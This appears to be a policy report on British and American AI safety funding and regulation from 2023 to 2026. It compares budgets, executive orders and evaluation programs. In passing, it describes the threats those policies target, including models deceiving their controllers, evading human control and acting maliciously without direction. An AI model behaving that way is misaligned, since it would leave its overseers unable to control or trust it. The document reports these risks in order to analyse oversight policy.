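| Budget line | Change from 2025–26 to 2026–27 |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | −£9.0 million |
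| AI in the public sector and the National Data Library | +£38.0 million |
| Digital Economy Unit, mainly for AI computing and investment in AI companies | +£150.3 million |
| All DSIT research and development | +£469.3 million |

UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, also plans to spend £240 million on large-scale computing in 2026–27. Not all of this is for AI, but the total equals the institute's four-year budget.

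These figures show that safety had a lower priority than promotion in the Spending Review, but they are weaker evidence that DSIT moved money from safety to promotion. The £9 million cut from the institute equals only 6 percent of the increase for the Digital Economy Unit, so DSIT could easily have afforded both safety and promotion. It gave no reason for the cut except that it was "in line with the Spending Review settlement".

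Spending on safety and spending on promotion also overlap. The AI Security Institute, which still reports funding of £66 million a year, says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. So when the government expands the AI Research Resource, the institute's researchers may benefit from money recorded as promotion. The institute also hired many of its staff through a team the government set up to recruit AI specialists under the Action Plan. The plan's supporters could fairly say that the institute would be worse off without it.

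The budget figures have two important gaps. First, they contain nothing comparable from before the turn to growth. DSIT recorded no R&D spending by the institute in 2024–25, and explained in the *Supplementary Estimate* that the institute "was established at the start of 2025-26". The institute was already testing models in 2024, so this cannot be literally true. The department probably paid for it from another part of its budget before 2025–26. The tables therefore don't show whether the institute had more or less money after January 2025 than before.

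Figures for actual spending are also missing. The 2025–26 and 2026–27 figures are budgets, and DSIT warns that its R&D table is not a firm spending commitment. The spending overview in the 2025–26 annual report breaks down £15.5 billion by large bodies and broad budget areas, but has no line for the institute. If the institute hired more slowly than planned, it may have spent less than £69 million, and the fall to £60 million would be smaller than it looks.

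The institute nevertheless grew, and by March 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models, according to the same annual report. It was renamed in February 2025, a change that Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, justified by its focus on risks with security implications. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a government spokesperson told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute had been one of only a handful of organizations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. The institute's growth suggests that the government did not want to give up on evaluating frontier models.

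### The money of 2026

Spending on British AI companies and equipment kept growing in 2026. In the same House of Lords exchange, the spokesperson said the government was investing £1.6 billion in "sovereign" AI, meaning AI capabilities under British control. This consisted of £500 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies and £1.1 billion for a plan to support chips and computing.

DSIT budgeted £49.8 million for the £500 million fund's loans and share purchases in 2026–27, about a tenth of the announced amount. The largest item in the hardware plan is £750 million for a national AI supercomputer, according to Government Technology's *£1.1 billion to back chip firms*. The government had promised the same sum to Edinburgh a year earlier, so adding up the announcements may count one machine twice.

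In July 2026, a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and moved its work to a larger Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, asked for assurances that the institute and the government's AI investment unit would maintain their momentum. He warned that such a reorganization takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models. The permanent legal footing promised in January 2025 would have given the institute some protection against this kind of reorganization.

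The new government was more interested in safety than Tarassenko may have feared. Narayan was now in the cabinet as minister for AI. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan (2026) called the safety of the British public a "non-negotiable priority" and promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". This reopened the possibility of a law, though there was no bill or date. Narayan also announced that the institute would play a significant part in shaping technical standards for AI.

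The money followed on 24 October, when the chancellor, John Healey, announced a package of AI measures ahead of the Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four programs under the heading "AI Security", as well as more money for the fund that invests in AI companies:

| Program | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing, research and technical standards |
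| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | A laboratory using AI to detect biological threats, better surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | AI tools that find weaknesses in important computer systems |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | AI agents for cyber defense |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million | Investment in British AI companies |

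EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) puts the total of the itemized amounts at £621 million, including £415 million for the four security programs. Two cyber programs and the biosecurity laboratory mainly use AI as a tool against hackers and diseases, so not all of the £415 million is safety money. But the Treasury justified them partly by the need to resist "AI-enabled threats", which would make them at least partly AI security. The package therefore contains £120 million for safety on a strict count and £415 million on the broadest. Both amounts exceed the £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, though the full package also funds chip design and other AI promotion.

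Companies are to provide some of the support for the biosecurity laboratory. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) advertises "up to £300mn of government funding and company commitments". The government's share is £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These credits cost the companies less than their list price and can't be used to pay salaries.

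The £120 million for the institute is more straightforward, but the Treasury gave no period for it. If the institute receives it in equal parts over the three years from 2027–28 to 2029–30, its yearly budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million, well above any earlier published figure. Over a longer period, the increase would be smaller. The new money equals half of the £240 million in the Spending Review and more than three times the £36 million that the institute would lose over four years by getting £60 million a year instead of £69 million. So far the money has only been announced, and later budgets and accounts will show how much of it the institute receives and spends.

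## How much safety stayed in American AI plans after the change of president?

President Trump revoked the main binding federal instructions on AI safety when he returned to office in January 2025. His administration's AI plan, published six months later, brought back much of the technical work, including tests of frontier models and research into how they fail, but only as recommendations. It did not bring back the requirement that companies report on their largest models, and it called for removing mentions of several social harms from federal guidance on AI risk.

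The American documents differ in legal force. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and the next president can revoke it without Congress's approval. It can impose duties on companies only where an existing law gives the president that power. A presidential memorandum works in much the same way, while an action plan does not have to bind anyone.

### What the Biden administration ordered

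President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), the order's official text, lists eight principles, the first of which is that AI "must be safe and secure". The order's strongest provision used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government make demands on industry for national defense, to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or deceiving the people who are supposed to control them.

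Developers had to tell the government what training runs they planned, who held a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and how they protected those weights from theft. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, these requirements applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report those too. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

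Most of the order's other safety provisions imposed duties on agencies. The standards agency NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming and start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. The Energy Department had to develop tests for nuclear, biological and chemical threats, and regulators of critical infrastructure had to assess the risks of AI every year. Agencies that fund life-science research had to require grant recipients to buy custom-made DNA from companies that screen for dangerous sequences and suspicious customers.

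A National Security Memorandum, NSM-25, followed in October 2024. Its text, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI policy documents as *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), has detailed instructions on testing. Within 180 days, the US AI Safety Institute was to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, malicious behavior without human direction, and the ability to automate the development of other dangerous models. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department were to build classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks. Agencies had to follow these instructions, but companies could refuse to take part.

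The memorandum, issued three months before the change of president, treated testing and competition as compatible. It also warned that the United States "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" and called for more computing facilities, faster permits and easier visas for AI specialists.

### Revocation and the new plan

Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to a note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Executive Order 14179, issued later that month, refers to the 2023 order as already revoked (Federal Register, 2025), although commentators often credit it with the revocation. It made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy and directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order, then suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with that aim. It contains no safety provision, but it called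 for an action plan within 180 days and a revision of the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI within 60 days.

The revocation mainly ended continuing duties, such as company reports and yearly risk assessments. Much of the one-off work was already due before the election, since NIST's 270-day deadline passed in July 2024. The review, however, put the finished work at risk. The 2024 memorandum stayed in force until June 2026, and its 180-day deadline for testing two models fell in April 2025, three months into the new presidency.

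America's AI Action Plan came out on 23 July 2025. Its introduction, which the Washington think tank CNAS annotated in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), describes the United States as in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan has about 100 recommendations under 30 headings, but no deadlines or funding amounts. *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), a note by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, describes the plan's goals as nonbinding.

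The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as archived by AGORA, has 23 recommendations under seven headings that deal largely with safety or AI security: research into how models work, evaluation, infrastructure cybersecurity, secure design, incident response, national security risks and biosecurity. Excluding infrastructure cybersecurity and secure design leaves 18, one of which repeats another word for word. Even so, this is a larger proportion than the 2 in 50 in Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Outside its introduction, the American plan uses the word "safety" only in "safety-critical", so counting uses of the word would miss almost all of this material.

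### The provisions compared

The table compares the two Biden documents with the January 2025 order and the Action Plan. "Dropped" means that the new documents have no equivalent, though some agencies may have continued the work.

| Group | Provision | Biden documents, 2023–2024 | Trump documents, January–July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Reports on large training runs and computing clusters | Binding on companies | None |
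| Dropped | Cloud companies' reports on foreign customers training large models | Binding instruction to propose a rule | None |
| Dropped | Yearly assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure | Binding on agencies | None |
| Dropped | Tests of frontier models for discrimination and threats to privacy | Binding on agencies where appropriate, voluntary for companies | None |
| Kept or recast | Tests of frontier models for national security risks | Binding on agencies, voluntary for companies | Recommendation to test in partnership with developers |
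| Kept or recast | Screening of DNA orders | Condition of federal life-science grants | Recommendation to cover all federally funded research institutions and enforce the rule |
| Kept or recast | Federal agencies' own use of AI | Binding minimum practices for uses that affect rights or safety | Binding instruction to revise the rules |
| Kept or recast | AI-generated images, audio and video | Binding instruction to write guidance on labeling and detection | Recommendations on detecting fake evidence in court |
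| Added or expanded | Interpretability, control and robustness | General research priority for agencies | Recommendation for a dedicated program under the defense research agency DARPA |
| Added or expanded | Incident response | Advisory board with this among its subjects | Recommendations for standards, response teams and revised government playbooks |
| Added or expanded | Evaluation science | Binding instructions to write guidelines and build test facilities | Recommendations for guidance to agencies, test facilities and meetings twice a year |
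| Added | Center for sharing information on AI security threats | None | Recommendation |
| Added | Evaluation of Chinese models for censorship and hidden flaws | None | Recommendation |

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and robustness is a model's ability to keep working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. The plan states that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It presents this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defense and other work where lives are at stake, so safety research becomes a way to use AI more widely. The 2024 memorandum had already told agencies to prioritize interpretability and robustness research. The plan added a proposal for a particular program and named an agency to lead it.

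The plan is stricter than the Biden order on DNA screening. The order allowed funding agencies to rely on a supplier's own statement that it followed the rules. The plan rejects "voluntary attestation", calls for enforcement, and adds a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. However, these are recommendations, and they provide no protection until an agency acts on them.

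The rules for federal agencies' own use of AI changed but remained binding. Biden's order called for minimum practices such as checking systems for discrimination, telling people when an agency used AI, and having a person review decisions that went against them. The Action Plan says the budget office has since reduced "onerous rules" in this area, though the German Marshall Fund says the rules for high-impact uses remained.

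### Misinformation, diversity and climate

A lot of attention went to a short recommendation that NIST revise its AI Risk Management Framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion ...". The framework is a voluntary guide to identifying and reducing the risks of AI systems.

Advice on preventing misinformation is a safety provision. Diversity is mostly a question of ethics, unless the revision also removes advice on testing systems for unfair treatment. Of the three subjects, climate change has the weakest connection to safety, since it concerns the effects of running AI more than how a model behaves.

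Under Biden, the framework mattered more than most voluntary guides. The 2023 order, as published in the Federal Register, directed agencies to incorporate the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure and then take steps to make at least parts of those guidelines mandatory. It also named the framework as a source for the minimum practices for federal use of AI. Revoking the order ended both instructions, so the proposed deletions would mainly affect organizations that follow the framework by choice.

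The motive for this recommendation looks domestic and ideological more than competitive. The plan puts it under a heading about free speech and American values, next to a proposal that the government buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "ideological bias". Removing climate change from a voluntary guide also does little to help American companies outpace Chinese ones.

### Did the plan gut safety?

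The argument that safety provisions were weakened rests on the 2025 AI Action Plan's lack of legal force. Companies lost their reporting duty, and no recommendation in the plan could replace it. The plan also tried to limit rules made by others. It told agencies to consider withholding some AI-related funding from states whose AI regulations might make that funding less effective, though it said states could still pass "prudent" laws. It also proposed reviewing the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations and settlements to find any that burdened AI innovation.

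Others think the plan keeps the technical core of safety policy. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) identified six areas in which the plan would increase oversight and reduce risk, including interpretability. It also warned that the provisions on state funding and "objective" language models could deepen partisan divisions. The table supports ARI's reading as far as technical subjects go. Evaluation, biosecurity and robustness all remain, and the plan is more specific than the Biden documents on incident response.

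But the reporting duty was also part of the technical core. An evaluator who depends on voluntary cooperation may not learn that a dangerous model exists until its developer chooses to mention it. The duty required companies to tell the government which models were coming, how well those models were protected and what the companies' own tests had found. Such a legal duty matters most for companies that are unwilling to cooperate. Willing companies could continue to cooperate without it, since the testing itself was voluntary under Biden too.

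The list of dangers to test for also became narrower. The 2024 memorandum included models that act maliciously without human direction. The Action Plan's section on frontier models lists cyberattacks, weapons and security vulnerabilities. Loss of control comes up only indirectly, in the proposed research on "AI control systems". "Gutted" fairly describes what happened to companies' obligations, but it is too strong for the plan's contents.

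### What had happened by late 2026

The clearest progress on the plan's safety items came in June 2026, almost a year after publication, when Trump signed two documents that turned some of them into instructions. An order of 2 June set up government testing of frontier models for cyber risks and a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued three days later, directed agencies to prioritize research on reliability, robustness, "steerability" and "controllability". In the memorandum, steerability means the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what AI researchers call alignment. The memorandum also ordered standard testing methods and a joint strategy for managing AI risks, both due within 120 days, by early October.

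The items had therefore reached different stages:

| Action Plan item | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluation of frontier models for national security risks | In place for cyber risks, with a framework that the White House finished in August |
| Sharing of information on vulnerabilities | Partly in place through the clearinghouse, which opened in July and deals with flaws in software generally |
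| Research on control and robustness | Ordered for national security agencies |
| Standards for AI assurance in intelligence work | Related testing methods ordered, with parts that may stay classified |

An order shows that the president wanted the work done, but agencies may still finish it late or badly. There is less evidence about the other items. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists the administration's main AI achievements since July 2025. It does not mention the DARPA program, the incident response standards, the DNA screening requirement or the revision of NIST's framework. This is weak evidence that they had stalled, because the list is short and promotional. The fact sheet does show that the administration could act quickly on a recommendation it cared about, since Trump signed an order against ideological bias in government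 AI in the same month as the plan.

NSPM-11 also rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum. The fact sheet justified this by saying that the older document had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the military dependent on single suppliers. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, objects that the replacement pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and gives agencies little guidance on how to protect them.

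The larger loss for safety may be that testing now focuses less on protecting the public. The 2024 memorandum ordered tests of models that companies planned to release to the public, including tests for biological and chemical risks. NSPM-11 is mainly about whether the military and intelligence agencies can rely on the systems they use. A model could pass every reliability test and still help a member of the public make a weapon.

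### Early access to new models

The White House's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, restored part of what the administration had removed. It requires agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

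| | 2023 order | 2024 memorandum | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' part | Compulsory reports | Voluntary testing | Voluntary early access |
| Models covered | At first, those above a computing threshold | Frontier models, with no numerical threshold | Models above a threshold of cyber capability |
| Main dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear risks, autonomy | Cyberattacks |
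| Main agency | Commerce Department | AI Safety Institute, with others for classified tests | NSA |

Computing power, the basis of the old threshold, is only a rough guide to danger. The new threshold, based on hacking ability, is better in one respect because it would also cover a smaller model with unusual hacking skills. But it would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking and dangerous in biology. The order also rules out using its provisions to create a compulsory license for new models, so it did not restore the reporting duty.

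Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing models before release. This slightly overstates the order's novelty, since the Action Plan had already recommended evaluating frontier models with their developers, but the order was the first to set deadlines and a period of access. An earlier draft, from May 2026, was stronger. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), it allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

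Legal commentators criticized the order for nearly opposite reasons. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argued that it created the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. Both criticisms can be right, because a government with no formal power to license models can still put heavy pressure on the companies that make them.

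In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that Trump administration officials had begun deciding which companies and other organizations could use the newest models. Developers had previously made that choice. OpenAI had already restricted its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request, but a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve model releases. By then, some people in the industry wanted Biden-style regulation back, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

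Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the White House had finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or say who had seen it. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of cyber tests could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass, but keeping the whole framework secret prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept claims about AI on "institutional faith".

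In October, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, and asked which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters for Britain, whose AI Security Institute relies on American companies for access to their models before release.

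## Did American federal money for AI evaluation and safety research fall?

Congress did not cut money for AI evaluation after the change of president, but it added very little. Since 2024, it has let the federal center that tests advanced models spend up to $10 million a year. Appropriations for all AI work at NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, rose from $51.0 million in 2025 to $56.0 million in 2026. Presidents' requests and NIST's actual spending changed much more, so someone who looks at only one kind of figure could conclude that funding fell or rose sharply.

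The American federal budget for 2025 covered October 2024 to September 2025, and Biden was president for less than four months of it.

### Ten million dollars and a larger request

The AI Safety Institute started with little money, and NIST, the agency that housed it, was also short of funds. In the 2024 budget, Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the institute. Senator Chuck Schumer, who announced the sum, called it a "strong down payment", according to Kowatek's *As NIST funding challenges persist, Schumer announces $10 million*. The same article mentions a Washington Post investigation that found a leaky roof, black mold and frequent blackouts in NIST's offices.

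NIST's other research money fell that year. Its main research account went from about $890 million in 2023 to $857 million in 2024, not counting earmarks for outside projects chosen by members of Congress. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, told a House committee in May 2024 that the agency had frozen hiring, taken on fewer students and postdocs, and cut back some programs, according to AIP's *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (2024). Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024) reported that Locascio expected to meet every deadline in Biden's AI order, but said it would be "very, very tough moving forward" without more money for the institute. Her testimony came eight months before Trump returned to office, so his administration can't be responsible for all of NIST's later difficulties.

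The Biden administration had already requested an additional $47.7 million and 44 posts for AI research, testing and standards in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024). The money was for NIST's AI work in general, not only for the institute. In *AI Highlights from the Biden Administrations FY2025 Budget Proposal*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, counted $65 million for AI across the whole Commerce Department.

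Congress never passed a regular 2025 budget for NIST. In March 2025, it passed a stopgap law that extended the 2024 funding structure until the end of September, according to a coalition letter published by the advocacy group Public Knowledge (2025). The institute kept its allowance of up to $10 million but did not get the proposed increase. This was a setback for evaluation, since the agency's director had said it needed the money. But Congress did not cut an existing program or single out AI, since the stopgap also held back other agencies' plans.

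### The cut that Congress rejected

Trump's budget request for 2026 looked much worse for NIST. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* requested $831.9 million, about $628 million less than in 2024, with 680 fewer positions and no increase for any program.

Almost half of that reduction, $303 million, came from leaving out the previous earmarks. Biden's 2025 request had also left out old earmarks, so this did not single out the agency. The other $325 million was a true cut. It would have ended federal support for a network of centers that advise small manufacturers ($175 million) and taken $150 million from research. NIST listed AI among the priorities that savings elsewhere would help fund, but it requested no extra money for AI work.

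Both chambers rejected the request. A House subcommittee proposed $1.28 billion for NIST (MeriTalk), and a Senate committee proposed $1.6 billion (Friedman, 2025, *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill*). In January 2026, the House and Senate agreed on $1.85 billion, by votes of 397 to 28 and 82 to 15. Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. Up to $10 million of this was for work through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute (Federal Budget IQ, *FY26 Appropriations*).

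NIST's total of $1.85 billion makes the agency look far richer than it was, because $663 million of that was earmarks. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), by the agency's directors of budget and policy, gives the totals with and without earmarks. Excluding them, NIST's budget rose by only 2.3 percent. The whole increase came from additional money for building maintenance, while the research account fell by 1.6 percent.

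| Budget, in $ million | All of NIST | Without earmarks | AI work | Evaluation center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 appropriation | 1,460.0 | 1,156.9 | – | Up to 10 |
| 2025 request (Biden) | 1,498.5 | 1,498.5 | 47.7 more | – |
| 2025 appropriation | 1,156.9 | 1,156.9 | 51.0 | Up to 10 |
| 2026 request (Trump) | 831.9 | 831.9 | No increase | – |
| 2026 appropriation | 1,847.1 | 1,183.9 | 56.0 | Up to 10 |
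| 2027 request (Trump) | 853.9 | 853.9 | 73.0 | 27 |

NIST's instructions allow it to spend up to $10 million on CAISI, but don't require it to spend that much. In its latest request, NIST lists the center's existing annual base funding as $11 million, slightly above that limit, perhaps because the center also draws on general AI money.

The rest of NIST's AI budget is only partly for safety. It pays for methods of measuring AI systems' performance, reliability and resistance to attack, and for technical standards that also help companies sell their products. The 2026 appropriation therefore contains about $11 million for safety excluding this work, or $56 million including it.

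### What NIST spent

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows that the agency obligated $38.2 million of the $51.0 million it had for AI in 2025. Obligating money means legally committing it, for example by signing a contract or employing someone. The payment may follow later, but obligations are the closest thing in these documents to a record of what an agency spent.

NIST obligated amounts equal to 97 percent of that year's appropriation for quantum technology and 98 percent for biotechnology, but only 75 percent for AI. It gave no reason for the difference. Congress passed the stopgap law almost halfway through the fiscal year, which would have delayed spending on all three technologies. The new administration's review of everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order could have held up new AI contracts in particular.

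Staff losses may also have contributed. NIST's research account paid for the equivalent of 2,490 full-time staff in 2023 and 2,218 in 2025, a fall of 11 percent, with two half-time employees counted as one. The 2024 hiring freeze probably explains some of the fall. The figures could understate departures in 2025 because they are averages over the fiscal year, so an employee who left at the end of March still counts as half.

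It is less clear how many of these people worked on AI. NIST reports 67 full-time equivalents in 81 AI posts for 2025, which suggests that 17 percent of the working time went unfilled. But the proportion is nearly the same in quantum and biotechnology, so NIST may have calculated all three figures from an agency-wide average. If the figures are accurate, vacancies don't explain why only AI spending fell so far behind. Authorized AI posts rose from 81 to 93 in 2026, although the research account as a whole lost 225 posts.

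The unspent money did not all go to waste. For 2026, NIST planned to obligate $70.0 million on AI, which is $14 million more than Congress appropriated for that year, because it could use money left over from earlier years. The same program therefore has three different histories:

- Presidents asked for $47.7 million more in 2025, no increase in 2026 and $17.0 million more in 2027.
- Congress appropriated $51.0 million in 2025 and $56.0 million in 2026, an increase of 10 percent.
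- NIST obligated $38.2 million in 2025 and planned to obligate $70.0 million in 2026, an increase of 83 percent.

A president's budget request is good evidence of what the administration wanted, but it can matter little once Congress has voted, as the 2026 budget shows. How much agencies then spend depends on hiring, contracts and when the money arrives.

The actual amount could be lower than the planned $70.0 million. Congress did not pass the 2026 budget until January, almost four months into the fiscal year. The timeline Gates and Szakal presented in June still showed NIST's 2026 spending plan under review in the executive branch.

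### AI becomes the only growing program

The Trump administration's budget request for 2027 would raise NIST's AI budget by 30 percent, from $56.0 million to $73.0 million, the only program increase in the request. The administration proposed cutting funding for quantum technology by 31 percent and for biotechnology by 34 percent, and again proposed ending support for small manufacturers. NIST's total budget would fall by 54 percent to $853.9 million. About two-thirds of that cut comes from removing earmarks. Excluding earmarks, the cut would be 28 percent.

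Almost all the new AI money would go to the evaluation center, whose budget would rise from $11 million to $27 million. Gates and Szakal put the new budget at $28 million, apparently because they include a routine adjustment for rising costs. NIST wants to spend $11 million of the increase on rapid testing of American and foreign models for abilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of frontier models, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". That phrase makes the $5 million hard to classify, because the money could pay for tests of whether a model's answers suit the government's politics, and not only for safety provisions such as published tests of whether a model can help build a weapon.

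The center would gain 34 posts, including five for evaluation scientists and two for specialists in offensive cyber operations. Salaries and benefits would take only about a third of the increase in the first year, since NIST expects to fill the posts gradually. Research contracts, computing services and equipment would account for much of the rest. In return, NIST promises to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029. Without the extra money, it expects to publish four or five a year.

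This request is evidence against the idea that the administration wanted to underfund evaluation, since it proposed expanding the center while cutting most of the agency around it. But the change came late, as NIST would have received more new AI money two years earlier if Congress had accepted the 2025 request. The 2027 increase is also smaller when compared with planned spending rather than appropriations, since $73.0 million is only 4 percent more than the $70.0 million that NIST hoped to commit in 2026.

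Supporters of evaluation have asked for more money by arguing that it helps the United States compete. Twenty-six organizations, including AI safety groups, universities and the software company Workday, signed an April 2026 letter to House appropriators, published by ARI (2026). They asked Congress to increase funding for NIST and CAISI, and argued that the agency's work on testing and interpretability was critical to keeping America's edge in AI. NIST similarly wrote that the increase would strengthen "America's technological and marketplace dominance". These arguments were meant to persuade and don't prove why anyone made the request, but they show that concern about competition can help increase funding for evaluation as well as reduce it.

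Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. On 13 May 2026, a House committee approved its version by 32 votes to 28, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). It would give NIST $1.3 billion, much more than Trump requested, mainly because it would keep the centers for manufacturers and add new earmarks. Research would get $725 million, slightly less than Trump requested and $119 million less than in 2026, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. At that level, NIST could expand AI evaluation only by cutting other research.

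The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill on 12 November. The committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary by its Republicans, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no amount for CAISI. A temporary law keeps the agencies running until 11 December 2026, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, so the $27 million is still only a request.

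### Research outside NIST

University research on AI safety depends partly on the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science. NSF's total budget fell from $9.06 billion in 2025 to $8.75 billion in 2026. For 2027, Trump requested $3.96 billion, a cut of 55 percent. The House bill would cut the budget by 20 percent to $7.0 billion, according to the *FY2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social scientists. The Senate committee proposed $8.8 billion.

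The 2027 request includes $655.2 million for AI research, less than the foundation had planned to spend in 2025. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives this figure but doesn't separate research on safe AI from work on making AI more capable, so it's unclear whether safety research would lose more or less than the rest. AI would do better than most other fields, since it would receive about a sixth of the foundation's much smaller budget.

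Under the 2027 request, safety researchers would still find it harder to get grants. The foundation expects that it would fund 7 percent of competitive proposals, down from 18 percent. It also proposed to abolish its directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences, which would probably hurt research on how AI affects people more than technical work on how models fail. COSSA notes that the House bill neither supports nor rejects this step. Congress refused most of the cuts to science proposed the previous year, so the request is a poor forecast of what researchers will receive.

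America's AI Action Plan recommended a DARPA safety research program without specifying a funding amount, so the program does not belong in any total of federal safety funding.

Federal spending on classified evaluation is even harder to track. The National Security Agency, which helps choose the models to test for cyber risks, has a secret budget. Spending on evaluation may have grown there, or in the Energy Department's classified work, without appearing in the accounts of NIST or the National Science Foundation. The public figures may exclude some of the most expensive testing.

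### The effect of inflation

Several of the small increases shrink or disappear after inflation. The table shows the effect of prices rising 3 percent a year. That rate may be a little pessimistic, since NIST allowed only 1.7 percent for rising costs in its 2027 AI budget.

| Budget line | Period | Change in dollars | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation center, ceiling set by Congress | 2024 to 2026 | None | −6% |
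| AI work at NIST, appropriations | 2025 to 2026 | +10% | +7% |
| AI work at NIST, actual and planned obligations | 2025 to 2026 | +83% | +78% |
| NIST research account, without earmarks | 2024 to 2026 | −2% | −7% |
| National Science Foundation, all research and operations | 2025 to 2026 | −3% | −6% |

Under the strictest definition of safety, funding held steady in dollars and fell slightly after inflation. If the center's true 2026 budget was the $11 million that NIST reports, however, it rose about 4 percent after inflation from $10 million in 2024. Either way, the change after inflation is less than a million dollars. NIST's broader AI budget clearly rose, but separate figures for it begin only in 2025, when a quarter of the money went unused. The last two rows cover the institutions around the evaluators, not safety funding itself. Those institutions, including the agency whose staff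 and offices the center shares, lost money after inflation.

The increase proposed for 2027 would more than offset all of this for the center. After three years of 3 percent inflation, $27 million would be worth about $25 million in 2024 prices, two and a half times the original allowance.

### The money for promotion

The federal government spends far more on building and using AI than on evaluating it. A modest example is the National AI Research Resource pilot, which gives researchers and students access to computing power and data. *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, by MacKenzie for Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that Congress provided $30 million for the pilot in 2026, three times the ceiling for CAISI. The National Science Foundation had requested the same amount for the pilot's second year in 2025, so this part of AI promotion did not surge either.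 Some of the pilot's users may study safety, so its funding is hard to count entirely as promotion.

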